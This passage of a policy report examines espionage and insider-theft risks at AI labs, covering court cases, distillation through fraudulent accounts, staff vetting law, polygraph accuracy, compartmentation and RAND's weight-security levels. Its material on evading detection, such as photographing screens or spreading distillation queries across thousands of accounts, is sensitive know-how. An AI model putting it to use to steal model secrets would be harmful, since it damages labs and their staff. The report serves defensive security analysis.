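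Impostors have also pretended to work for AI labs. In February 2026 hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for comments on the military use of Anthropic's model Claude. From July they impersonated two former US officials and invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist. In later messages they sent malicious files or tried to obtain passwords. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the findings of Proofpoint, the security company that uncovered the campaign.

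Proofpoint attributes the hacking campaign to a group aligned with China, based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint thinks they wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to obtain technology. An Anthropic security team monitoring its own network might never have seen the messages.

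US authorities have also charged a Russian with stalking Palantir employees. Constantin lists the case among the reasons for Silicon Valley's new interest in state espionage. Stalking could be a way to intimidate or recruit staff, but stalking alone is not evidence of either, and Palantir is not a frontier lab. The Nvidia affair calls for similar caution because it concerns suspicions about a personal relationship and has led to no theft charge.

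### Theft for a rival employer

Several of the most detailed accusations involve engineers and a rival company rather than foreign governments. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Li, in August 2025 and sued OpenAI a month later. Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another engineer, Fraiture, allegedly copied code and internal material to a personal device before joining OpenAI, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. OpenAI has said it has no interest in other labs' secrets.

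Even if xAI could prove the copying, it would struggle to show that OpenAI had used the code. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out that the inner workings of large models are mostly opaque, so nobody may be able to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability without searching the other company's systems and development history.

Apple has sued OpenAI too. It alleges that Liu, an engineer who had left for OpenAI, kept receiving secrets from a colleague still at Apple, then coached that colleague for an OpenAI interview by recommending confidential material to study. Apple also claims that he used the colleague's work computer to get into its network (Fortune, 2026). According to DZone, OpenAI says Liu opened the files to help former colleagues with Apple work and that the files had nothing to do with his new job. Much of the evidence is under seal.

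The alleged methods would work equally well for a spy: a friend who still has access, a job offer as the reward, and a personal cloud account. An insider-risk investigator could not tell from the first suspicious download whether a spy was responsible.

Lists of AI espionage often include one more prosecution, although it concerns phones. Prosecutors accuse Samaneh Ghandali, her husband and her sister, all former Silicon Valley engineers or interns, of stealing processor secrets from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. Courthouse News reports that Samaneh Ghandali allegedly transferred about 300 files before Google cut off her access in 2023. Prosecutors say she and her husband later photographed hundreds of computer screens, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran*. A lab's monitoring software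 would have trouble detecting this, because photographing a screen creates no record of a copied file.

### Which routes and which assets

The table sorts the cases by how someone got in, or tried to, and what they were after.

| Case | Route | Asset | State link | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Employee | Chip and supercomputer designs | China; judge found the evidence insufficient | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing |
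| Alfozan, OpenAI | Employee | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Contacts with Saudi Arabia alleged; no espionage charge | Awaiting trial |
| Li and Fraiture, xAI | Departing employees | Source code (alleged) | None alleged | Civil suits |
| Liu, Apple | Former employee with a contact inside | Product secrets (alleged) | None alleged | Civil suit |
| Ghandali and relatives, Google | Employees | Phone-processor designs (alleged) | Iran alleged | Charged |
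| False identities, Anthropic | Applicant | Unknown | Not stated | No public prosecution |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Intrusion | Algorithmic insights | None known | No public prosecution |
| Impersonation of AI insiders | Approach to policy experts | Email accounts, policy information | China, according to Proofpoint | No public prosecution |
| Palantir | Approach to staff | Unknown | Suspected | Stalking charge |

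Most cases in the table involve employees, but that doesn't prove that employees are the main danger. An employee who steals can be identified more easily and usually lives in the same country as the court, while a hacker abroad may be unknown and out of its reach. Prosecutors can therefore bring many more cases against insiders even if outsiders steal just as much.

No publicly documented case involves a foreign state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The nearest incidents were leaks that began with people the developers had willingly given copies to. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a compressed version of an older model made by Mistral, a French AI company. Both companies needed to limit who received the weights more than they needed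 counterintelligence staff.

The lack of a known model theft is mildly reassuring, since a lab has a fair chance of noticing when files that large leave its servers. But a government that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to use it secretly, and the lab would gain little by disclosing the theft.

### Distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, written by people or by a program, through ordinary customer accounts. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities, such as writing code or working through a problem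 in steps, without the developer needing to see the stronger model's weights.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Staff vetting does nothing to prevent this, because the people asking the questions are customers and don't need help from anyone inside the company. Each account held under 700 exchanges on average, which one person using Claude heavily for office work might reach in a few months. The pattern shows up only when someone compares accounts and finds related questions coming from thousands of them.

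Stopping distillation is therefore the job of the teams that look for customers who misuse a lab's products. They can check who is behind an account, limit how much each account can query the model, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The lab can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers. An insider could help a distiller by explaining how the lab detects such accounts, but distillation doesn't require one.

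Distillation is also less clearly theft than anything in the table. It is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms bar customers from using outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as standard practice in talks in July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. A US official quoted in the report considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

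If the official is right, the largest transfer of ability from American labs to Chinese ones has happened through questions put to the American models, and former counterintelligence officers in insider-risk jobs could have done very little about it. But a distilled model may be weaker than the original on tasks the questions did not cover, and the distiller still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Distillation also reveals little about how the lab built the original, so it is a poor substitute for stealing algorithmic insights.

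### What nobody has counted

The known thieves may be unusually clumsy. Ding put Google's documents in an account that Google ran, yet he went undetected for over a year. Someone who memorised a short training recipe and explained it to a friend in person would leave nothing for an investigator to find. Outsiders also couldn't easily infer the theft from a rival's next model, for the same reason that xAI would struggle to prove that OpenAI had used its code.

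Labs also don't disclose everything they find. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, and only because people talked to a newspaper. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks promptly, and Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. But the rule doesn't cover leaks that involve no cyberattack, such as an employee telling secrets to a friend. The FBI may also want to keep a case quiet while it watches a suspect, and intelligence agencies rarely explain publicly how they know what a foreign service has stolen.

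Public accounts can also overstate espionage. The press and officials described both Ding and Alfozan as spies before judges found the evidence of spying lacking. Prosecutors in Silicon Valley have made AI and chip secrets a priority, according to the OECD's *AI Trade Secret Theft and Espionage Cases Proliferate in Silicon Valley* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. A rise in cases might therefore reflect more investigation rather than more theft.

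Nobody can calculate a rate of espionage from this material. If Ding and Alfozan were both working for foreign states, there would have been about four such employees if investigators catch half of them, or about a hundred if they catch one in fifty. The public evidence is compatible with either figure or with zero.

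## How far can a lab copy government vetting of staff?

Former CIA and FBI officers who join a lab have spent their careers under the government's security clearance system and are likely to model the lab's vetting on it. A lab can ask many of the same questions, but as a private company it has far weaker ways of checking the answers. California law also forbids some of the questions, which affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because they have their headquarters there.

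### How a clearance works

Nobody can apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work, has to sponsor the person for a job that requires access to classified information. The company first needs its own clearance, which it can get only if a government customer or another cleared company has a reason to share such information with it.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. The applicant lists ten years of addresses and jobs, relatives, close foreign contacts, trips abroad, foreign property, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health history. Lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

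Investigators check the answers, usually for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. For a Secret clearance they rely mainly on records, including FBI criminal files and credit reports. For Top Secret they also interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbours, and ask the colleagues and neighbours who else knows the applicant. This makes it harder for applicants to steer investigators towards friends who will speak well of them.

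Officials called adjudicators make the decision, using 13 government-wide guidelines. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it.

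An applicant whose mother lives in Shanghai, for example, raises a concern about foreign influence because Chinese officials could put pressure on her. Adjudicators consider how close the applicant is to her, what she does for a living, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. Unexplained wealth counts against an applicant, and so do large unpaid debts, since someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets. Debts count for much less if they followed a divorce or an illness and the applicant is paying them off. Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which means denying the clearance.

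If the government intends to refuse an applicant, it gives the reasons in writing and the applicant can respond. Contractors' employees can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, call witnesses and appeal to a board. Courts follow the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* and rarely reconsider the decision itself.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. It has largely replaced those reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly search criminal, financial and other records for anything new. Security officers can now learn of an arrest within days. Cleared staff also have to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts.

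### What a private employer can do at each step

A lab can sponsor clearances for employees who work on a classified contract, and OpenAI employs people to manage those clearances. A lab usually can't sponsor clearances for the researchers who train its commercial models, because their work doesn't require classified information. It therefore has to design its own checks for most of its staff.

A lab can begin with a questionnaire. The most useful questions may be about outside jobs, company directorships and paid advice to other organisations, since Ding became an executive of one Chinese company and founded another while Google employed him. But federal disability law bars medical questions before a job offer. California bars employers from asking about criminal convictions before a conditional offer, and from asking about past cannabis use unless the job requires a federal background investigation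 or clearance. Questions about relatives abroad are lawful in some forms but can lead to claims of national-origin discrimination. An applicant who lies risks losing the job, but that is a weak deterrent for a spy who could not have got the job by answering truthfully.

Most employers hire a background-check company to check the answers by searching court records and confirming degrees and past jobs. Former employers often confirm only dates and job titles because they fear lawsuits, though a federal investigator can usually get them to say more. Labs have no general right to search the FBI's criminal files and no access to the intelligence agencies' files. The lack of intelligence files is more serious, because they may be the only records that identify an applicant's friendly business contact as a foreign intelligence officer.

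Checking records also does little good if the applicant is using someone else's identity. KnowBe4's North Korean recruit passed a background check by using a real person's stolen identity. A lab can make impersonation harder at little cost by meeting applicants in person, inspecting their documents, and making sure that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an outside company compiles a report on an applicant, even if the report has nothing to do with credit. The employer has to tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it has to give them a copy and a chance to dispute mistakes. Federal agencies can sometimes skip these notices in national-security investigations, but a lab can't, so a spy who applies will know about the background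 check.

The Act also stops background-check companies from reporting most negative information that is more than seven years old, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which include nearly every job at a lab. California also has a seven-year limit on reporting criminal convictions, and it applies whatever the job pays.

California generally forbids employers to use credit reports in hiring. It makes exceptions for managers and for jobs with access to trade secrets, which probably cover most of a lab's researchers. A lab can therefore look at an applicant's debts much as the government does. But a credit report shows only what someone owes to ordinary lenders, so it wouldn't show a payment from a foreign consultant or a loan from an uncle.

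Social media is the one area where a lab can check almost as much as the government can. A California employer may read public posts but can't ask for passwords or make applicants open private accounts in front of an interviewer. It can ask for private material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Federal clearance investigators may read only public posts and can't ask for passwords either.

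A lab could adopt most of the 13 guidelines as they stand. Their lists of facts that reduce a concern would be particularly useful, because a recruiter without them may treat every debt or foreign relative as a danger. The adjudicator's independence would be harder to copy. Someone outside the research manager's team should decide whether a candidate's finances are a problem, because the manager may have spent four months recruiting that candidate. The allegiance guideline carries a legal risk in California, which bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

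Private employers don't have to offer an appeal beyond the chance to correct a background report. A lab could still give written reasons and have a second person review each refusal, and would lose little by doing so.

Companies already sell a limited form of continuous vetting, in which they repeatedly search criminal records. Investors are also funding related products. Yardstik, a start-up that helps employers "keep tabs on their staff", raised $30 million in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Workplace fraud monitoring startup Yardstik raises $30M*). Employment lawyers generally advise California companies to notify staff and get permission again before each new report. A lab can learn more from its own computer logs, which it can examine much more freely.

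### What the labs do, and what they can buy

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, Constantin reports, but not what the vetting involves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI had tightened its own vetting by July 2025, citing another Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Vetting employees wouldn't have prevented such training, so perhaps alarm about a Chinese rival made it easier for security staff to get approval for measures they already wanted.

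Michael Evanoff has given more specific advice. He ran diplomatic security at the US State Department and is now global chief security officer at Verkada, a physical security company. He thinks AI companies are especially vulnerable because they haven't yet developed the habits of the aerospace and defence industries. In *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026), he says companies whose work affects national security should combine a background check with social and financial due diligence, a review of social media and sometimes a polygraph. He also recommends that companies repeat checks periodically after hiring, including financial ones, and watch for changes in an employee's way of life that could expose them to coercion. Verkada benefits when companies worry about security, though Evanoff's hiring advice mostly concerns things that other firms sell.

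Financial checks may work less well at a lab than in government. Suddenly buying a large house is suspicious for an official on a known salary, but an AI researcher who does so has probably sold shares. Debt may be more informative than sudden wealth, but high salaries make it a less likely motive, and a coerced employee may have no money problems.

Strider, an American intelligence company, sells something closer to counterintelligence. Its analysts search public documents, many of them in Chinese, for people's and organisations' links to foreign governments, such as a place in a state talent programme or a post at a military university. According to Constantin, Strider's chief executive has said that Big Tech is now a target "in the same way" as countries. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in customers believing it.

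If Google had regularly done this kind of research, it might have found Ding's name in Chinese business records before he resigned. An ordinary American background check would have found nothing, and a check at hiring would have come years too early.

But such searches can easily identify the wrong person. Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet lose their characters and tones, so two unrelated engineers can appear under the same name. A lab that buys a report on an applicant may have to follow the notice rules of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would give the applicant a chance to point out a mistake. Before relying on any supplier, a lab would want to know how many of the people the supplier flags turn out to be harmless.

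### Polygraphs and the law

Most private employers couldn't legally follow Evanoff's suggestion of a polygraph when they hire. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, they can't require or even suggest a lie detector test, or punish anyone for refusing one. Before the Act, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing polygraphs, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

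Congress exempted government employers from its limits on polygraph tests, so the FBI and the Secret Service could go on testing their applicants. Defence and intelligence agencies can also test contractors' employees who work on their secrets. Only the agency may give the test, so a classified contract doesn't allow a lab to test its own staff. Other exemptions cover certain security-guard companies and drug manufacturers.

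The exemption most relevant to a lab is for investigations. If an employer has suffered a specific loss, such as a theft or an act of industrial espionage, it may ask an employee to take a polygraph. The employee must have had access to whatever was lost, and the employer must reasonably suspect that person and explain why in writing beforehand. The employee can refuse, and the employer can't dismiss anyone solely for refusing or failing. After finding the recorder in its conference room, OpenAI could perhaps have asked a suspect to take a test, but it couldn't have tested everyone who worked on the floor.

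The Act also covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices, so a lab would probably break the law if it used an AI version on applicants. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that critics argue AI-aided scanning of voices and faces for signs of lying lacks scientific support and will compound errors.

### How well polygraphs find spies

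A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the record whether the answers are true. People often react when they lie, but they also react when they fear being disbelieved, so an honest person may look like a liar. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the best-known review of the evidence, warned that honest members of stigmatised groups may show the reactions that examiners expect from liars. This should worry any lab that already suspects its foreign staff.

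The National Research Council used 57 studies to measure the polygraph's accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually a mock crime, and only four also simulated the general questions that agencies use to screen staff. The Council compared the studies using an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86.

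That accuracy is much better than chance, but the Council thought it overstated how well the test works in real life, especially for screening. "Did you take the money?" is a clear question for someone who stole $20 in an experiment an hour ago. "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" is much vaguer, and an honest official may worry about a remark made at dinner years ago. People can also learn to distort the results, and a spy backed by a government has time to practise. Studies suggest that silently counting backwards can change someone's physical reaction to a question, according to IT World Canada.

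To show what this means for a large workforce, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it thought a polygraph could achieve. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a fail. The table shows the results for a strict standard, which fails more people, and a lenient one.

| Standard | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
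|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

Under the strict standard, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. The lenient standard raises that to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and stay in their jobs. No standard avoids both problems. The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

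Polygraphs can still be useful if people believe they work. The Council thought they probably deterred some bad candidates from applying and led others to confess. Even where the law allows polygraphs, a lab can't count on either effect without misleading its staff about the test. An agency that believes in its polygraph may also relax its other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

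Congress told the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to rework its polygraph programme in light of the Council's findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Other parts of the government still rely on polygraphs. In 2026 the Pentagon used them to search for a leaker, and Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, saw the tests as a sign of how far the Pentagon would go to stop leaks. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, wrote in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the tests can seem to offer more certainty than they do. A lab that hires former CIA staff may therefore find that they either trust polygraphs or doubt them.

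### Five spies among 5,000 employees

The same arithmetic applies to any screen, whether it uses a polygraph, a credit report or risk-scoring software. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its screen flags 80% of the spies and 10% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and generous for a check of someone's finances or foreign contacts.

The screen flags four of the five spies and about 500 (10%) of the other 4,995 people. Only four of the roughly 504 people flagged are spies, so a flagged employee is more than 99% likely to be innocent.

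If investigators spent two working days on each person, about four of them would need a year to get through the list. They would have no reason to look at the fifth spy, who had passed. If the lab had only one spy, the list would be almost as long, and on average fewer than one in 600 people on it would be guilty. If the lab had no spies, which the public evidence can't rule out, 500 innocent people would still be on the list.

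The lab could do better by combining independent signals. Before screening, there is one spy for every 999 innocent employees. A spy is eight times as likely as an innocent employee to fail this screen, so among those who fail there are eight spies for every 999 innocent employees. A second, equally good screen would multiply the ratio by eight again, and so would a third.

| Screens failed | Innocent people | Spies, on average | Share who are spies |
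|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 4 | 1 in 126 |
| Two | 50 | 3.2 | 1 in 17 |
| Three | 5 | 2.6 | 1 in 3 |

Three screens produce a list that one investigator could work through in a few weeks, but they miss almost half the spies, and two out of three people on the list have done nothing wrong. The Council thought that combining methods should improve detection but found no serious studies of it.

The improvement also depends on the screens making different mistakes, and the obvious screens make the same ones. An engineer whose parents live in Shenzhen will have close relatives abroad, travel there often and perhaps send money. Three screens based on those facts would flag the same innocent person three times, and the lab would mistake this for strong evidence. An unexplained download of another team's files would add much more evidence, because having parents abroad doesn't make anyone more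 likely to do it.

Investigators are better placed when they know that something has happened. Suppose one of the 200 people who could have entered a room hid a recorder there. Each person starts with a one in 200 chance of being responsible, and failing the same screen raises that to about one in 26, which still isn't enough to accuse anybody. In the OpenAI case, a hidden camera was far more useful than a general screen would have been.

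A lab can therefore reasonably use a screen to decide whose records to look at first, but the result is a very poor reason to dismiss someone. The National Research Council gave agencies much the same advice about polygraphs, saying that if they used them at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. It warned that an agency that acts on the results directly may have to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees. For a lab short of good researchers, that could do more harm than the theft it hoped to prevent.

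Labs can reduce false alarms by screening fewer people. If only 100 employees can copy the model weights, a strict check of that group would wrongly flag about ten, and investigators could examine each case properly. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter limits on what employees can access, which would also limit what an undetected spy could take.

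Vetting only a small group works less well for protecting algorithmic insights, because most of a lab's researchers may know something worth stealing. In its study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) pointed out that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need access to its weights.

### Should the government vet lab staff?

The government could fill several of the gaps in a lab's own checks. It can search intelligence files, prosecute people who lie to it, and keep a record of candidates rejected by one lab in case they apply to another. It is also under less pressure than a lab to fill a vacancy quickly. The lab would learn whether each person had passed, even if officials kept the reasons secret.

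Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early, forceful case for this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become so important to military power that labs would need security clearances and extreme vetting, and he doubted that private companies could protect themselves from a determined state without government help. His argument depends on that forecast. If a lab's models were as important as nuclear weapons designs, the public would have a strong interest in who could copy them, whatever the lab preferred.

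Official policy has moved towards more cooperation between government and AI labs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told several agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against threats, including insiders. In June 2026 a presidential memo told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). None of this appears to have made clearances compulsory, since Anthropic's advertisement for people to investigate its own staff doesn't mention one. If anyone in Congress formally proposed clearances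 for all lab staff in 2025 or 2026, the proposal got little attention.

Requiring full clearances would exclude nearly all foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the research workforce. The requirement would have kept Ding and Alfozan away from their employers' secrets, but only because neither was a US citizen, and it would also have shut out thousands of colleagues whom nobody suspects. Clearances are also slow: a Top Secret case can easily take more than six months, and a researcher with offers from three labs won't wait that long. A lab could let new recruits start on less sensitive work, though for many researchers there may not be much of it.

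The government could also use clearances to put pressure on a company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered that clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, be suspended pending a review. If everyone at a lab needed a clearance, a president could stop its research by suspending those clearances. Courts would offer limited protection because they are reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions.

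A narrower scheme would avoid some of these problems, and the United States already has models that let employers use government records without workers needing a security clearance. Scientists who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins, including those at private companies and universities, must pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. Most foreign nationals can pass. Operators of nuclear power plants must send the FBI the fingerprints of staff with unescorted access, and must also run their own background and psychological checks.

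Congress could authorise a similar check for the few people at AI labs who can copy model weights, with a time limit, written reasons where possible and an independent appeal. The FBI could search for false identities and known intelligence contacts far better than a lab can, and checking so few people would keep the number of false alarms manageable. It would still flag innocent people and miss some spies, and a foreign service could wait until after the check to approach someone. The case for extending full clearances to everyone at a lab is much weaker, because the errors would fall on thousands of people and the government would gain a great deal of power over the company.

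## How do labs restrict access to secrets, and what does that cost research?

Some spies will pass any check, so labs also use compartmentation, sharing each secret only with the employees who need it for their work. This limits what a spy can take, but also what honest researchers can learn from each other.

### How governments divide up secrets

The US government classifies information by how much its release could harm national security. Releasing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, people must have the right clearance and also need the information for their work, a condition called need-to-know. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies the Russian navy can't browse files on Chinese missiles out of interest.

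The most sensitive programmes have their own compartments within these levels, often with codewords. Before "reading in" a newcomer, the people who run the compartment check that the person needs access. They explain the rules, have the newcomer sign a nondisclosure agreement and add the name to an access list. If the secret leaks, investigators can start with the names on that list instead of the whole agency.

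Officials usually handle this material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with soundproofing, alarms and controlled entry, where staff can't bring their phones. For a few assets, such as nuclear weapons, the government also has a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with them, so anyone who wanted to tamper with one would need an accomplice. The NSA adopted a similar rule for some system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a vast number of its files.

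Governments have had trouble with both too much compartmentation and too little. The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies had failed to share information that might have helped them uncover the plot, and urged them to think in terms of a "need to share". The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network with very many users, and in 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied about 250,000 of them.

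### What OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have adopted

OpenAI's version of compartmentation is called "tenting". The Financial Times described it in July 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarises the main points. Employees could work only on projects they had specific permission for. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the codename Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, so in a shared office they had to know who those colleagues were before talking about it.

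Anyone who had worked in a government compartment would recognise the codename and the list, but a tent has less legal force behind it. An official who leaks classified information can go to prison under laws written for that purpose. OpenAI can dismiss and sue an employee, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal trade-secret case. The tent would help such a case because it is evidence that the company guarded the secret.

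OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and stricter entry rules at its data centres. It kept sensitive technology on offline computers and let its other internal systems connect to the internet only if someone had explicitly approved the connection. Many companies instead block only the destinations they know to be dangerous, so a thief can send files to any site the security team hasn't blocked. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them.

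By November 2026, some labs kept secret work in separate physical spaces. OpenAI's offices had "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and its private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules, Constantin writes, again citing the Financial Times. Meta's Superintelligence Lab had a building in Menlo Park that other employees could not enter. Even Meta's senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit, which follows the government principle that rank alone does not entitle someone to see a secret. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had access controls, but Constantin gives no details.

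A closed building keeps whiteboards and corridor conversations away from the rest of the company, but it doesn't separate the people inside. OpenAI's tents also separate researchers from one another, so they probably protect more information and hinder research more. Neither stops people from stealing what their own jobs require them to see. Ding, for example, had legitimate access to confidential designs at Google. Rules about who may attend a meeting also don't help much if someone else can get into the room beforehand. OpenAI found the recorder in its executive conference room more than a year after the first reports of tenting.

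### Five levels for protecting model weights

The most widely used framework for this work is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should usually stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Measures that affect staff |
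|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security training; access only for relevant groups |
| SL2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | No weights on laptops; regular training; fake phishing emails as a test |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee's own access | Background checks for all; caps on access to weights; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
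| SL4 | Leading state, in a routine operation | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | No phones or laptops near the weights; closer monitoring; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Nobody alone with the system; armed guards; several people approve any removal of data |

Employees would notice the biggest change at SL3. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and RAND warns that this level doesn't address insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks. At SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Staff with access to the weights would also go through extensive screening every six months.

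At SL4, people with direct access are subject to something like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors the fitness of people who work with nuclear weapons. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto decisions about products and offices. At least ten members should have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, in both attack and defence. Few people outside the NSA, the military and their foreign counterparts have legally carried out such attacks, so a lab that followed this recommendation would have to recruit former officials.

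The experts agreed on the basics but disagreed about the highest levels of security. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

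### Where the labs stand

Labs' published policies mainly show what the labs intend to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists model weight security as one of the common elements. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's scale and recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do.

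One newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. Even that rating may be too high. RAND expects suppliers to an SL3 lab to be as secure as the lab itself if they can reach sensitive material. The newsletter describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. But using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, so the breach is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects the weights.

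Outsiders will find it hard to settle the question. RAND advises labs at SL4 to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, so a lab with better defences may publish less about them.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present the first revision of a standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI data centres need security rules that are designed to preserve productivity and are easy to update. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with the same aim. A lab would still have to build what the standard describes, and parts of that could take years.

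### Confining what people know

The 2024 framework depends on guarding the weights in a few places, but a lab can't do that with algorithmic insights that researchers carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 report therefore added six methods of attack to the earlier list, including looking over someone's shoulder. A person who sees a screen for a minute may well remember a training method, though they couldn't take away a terabyte of weights that way.

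They set out five insight security levels, which correspond to the same five attackers and supplement the measures for weights. They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who is choosing training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on it.

- **Level 1.** Chen logs in and reads the whole recipe, as any employee could. A thief with any employee's password could read it too.
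- **Level 2.** Chen's manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary. The lab relies on managers to share only what colleagues need. It also has a formal procedure for people who leave, and protects staff who report security problems.
- **Level 3.** Each team's work has a codeword, an access list and its own nondisclosure agreement. A researcher on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the method and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. Staff can't use personal devices or USB sticks for this work, and security officers make random checks of their desks.
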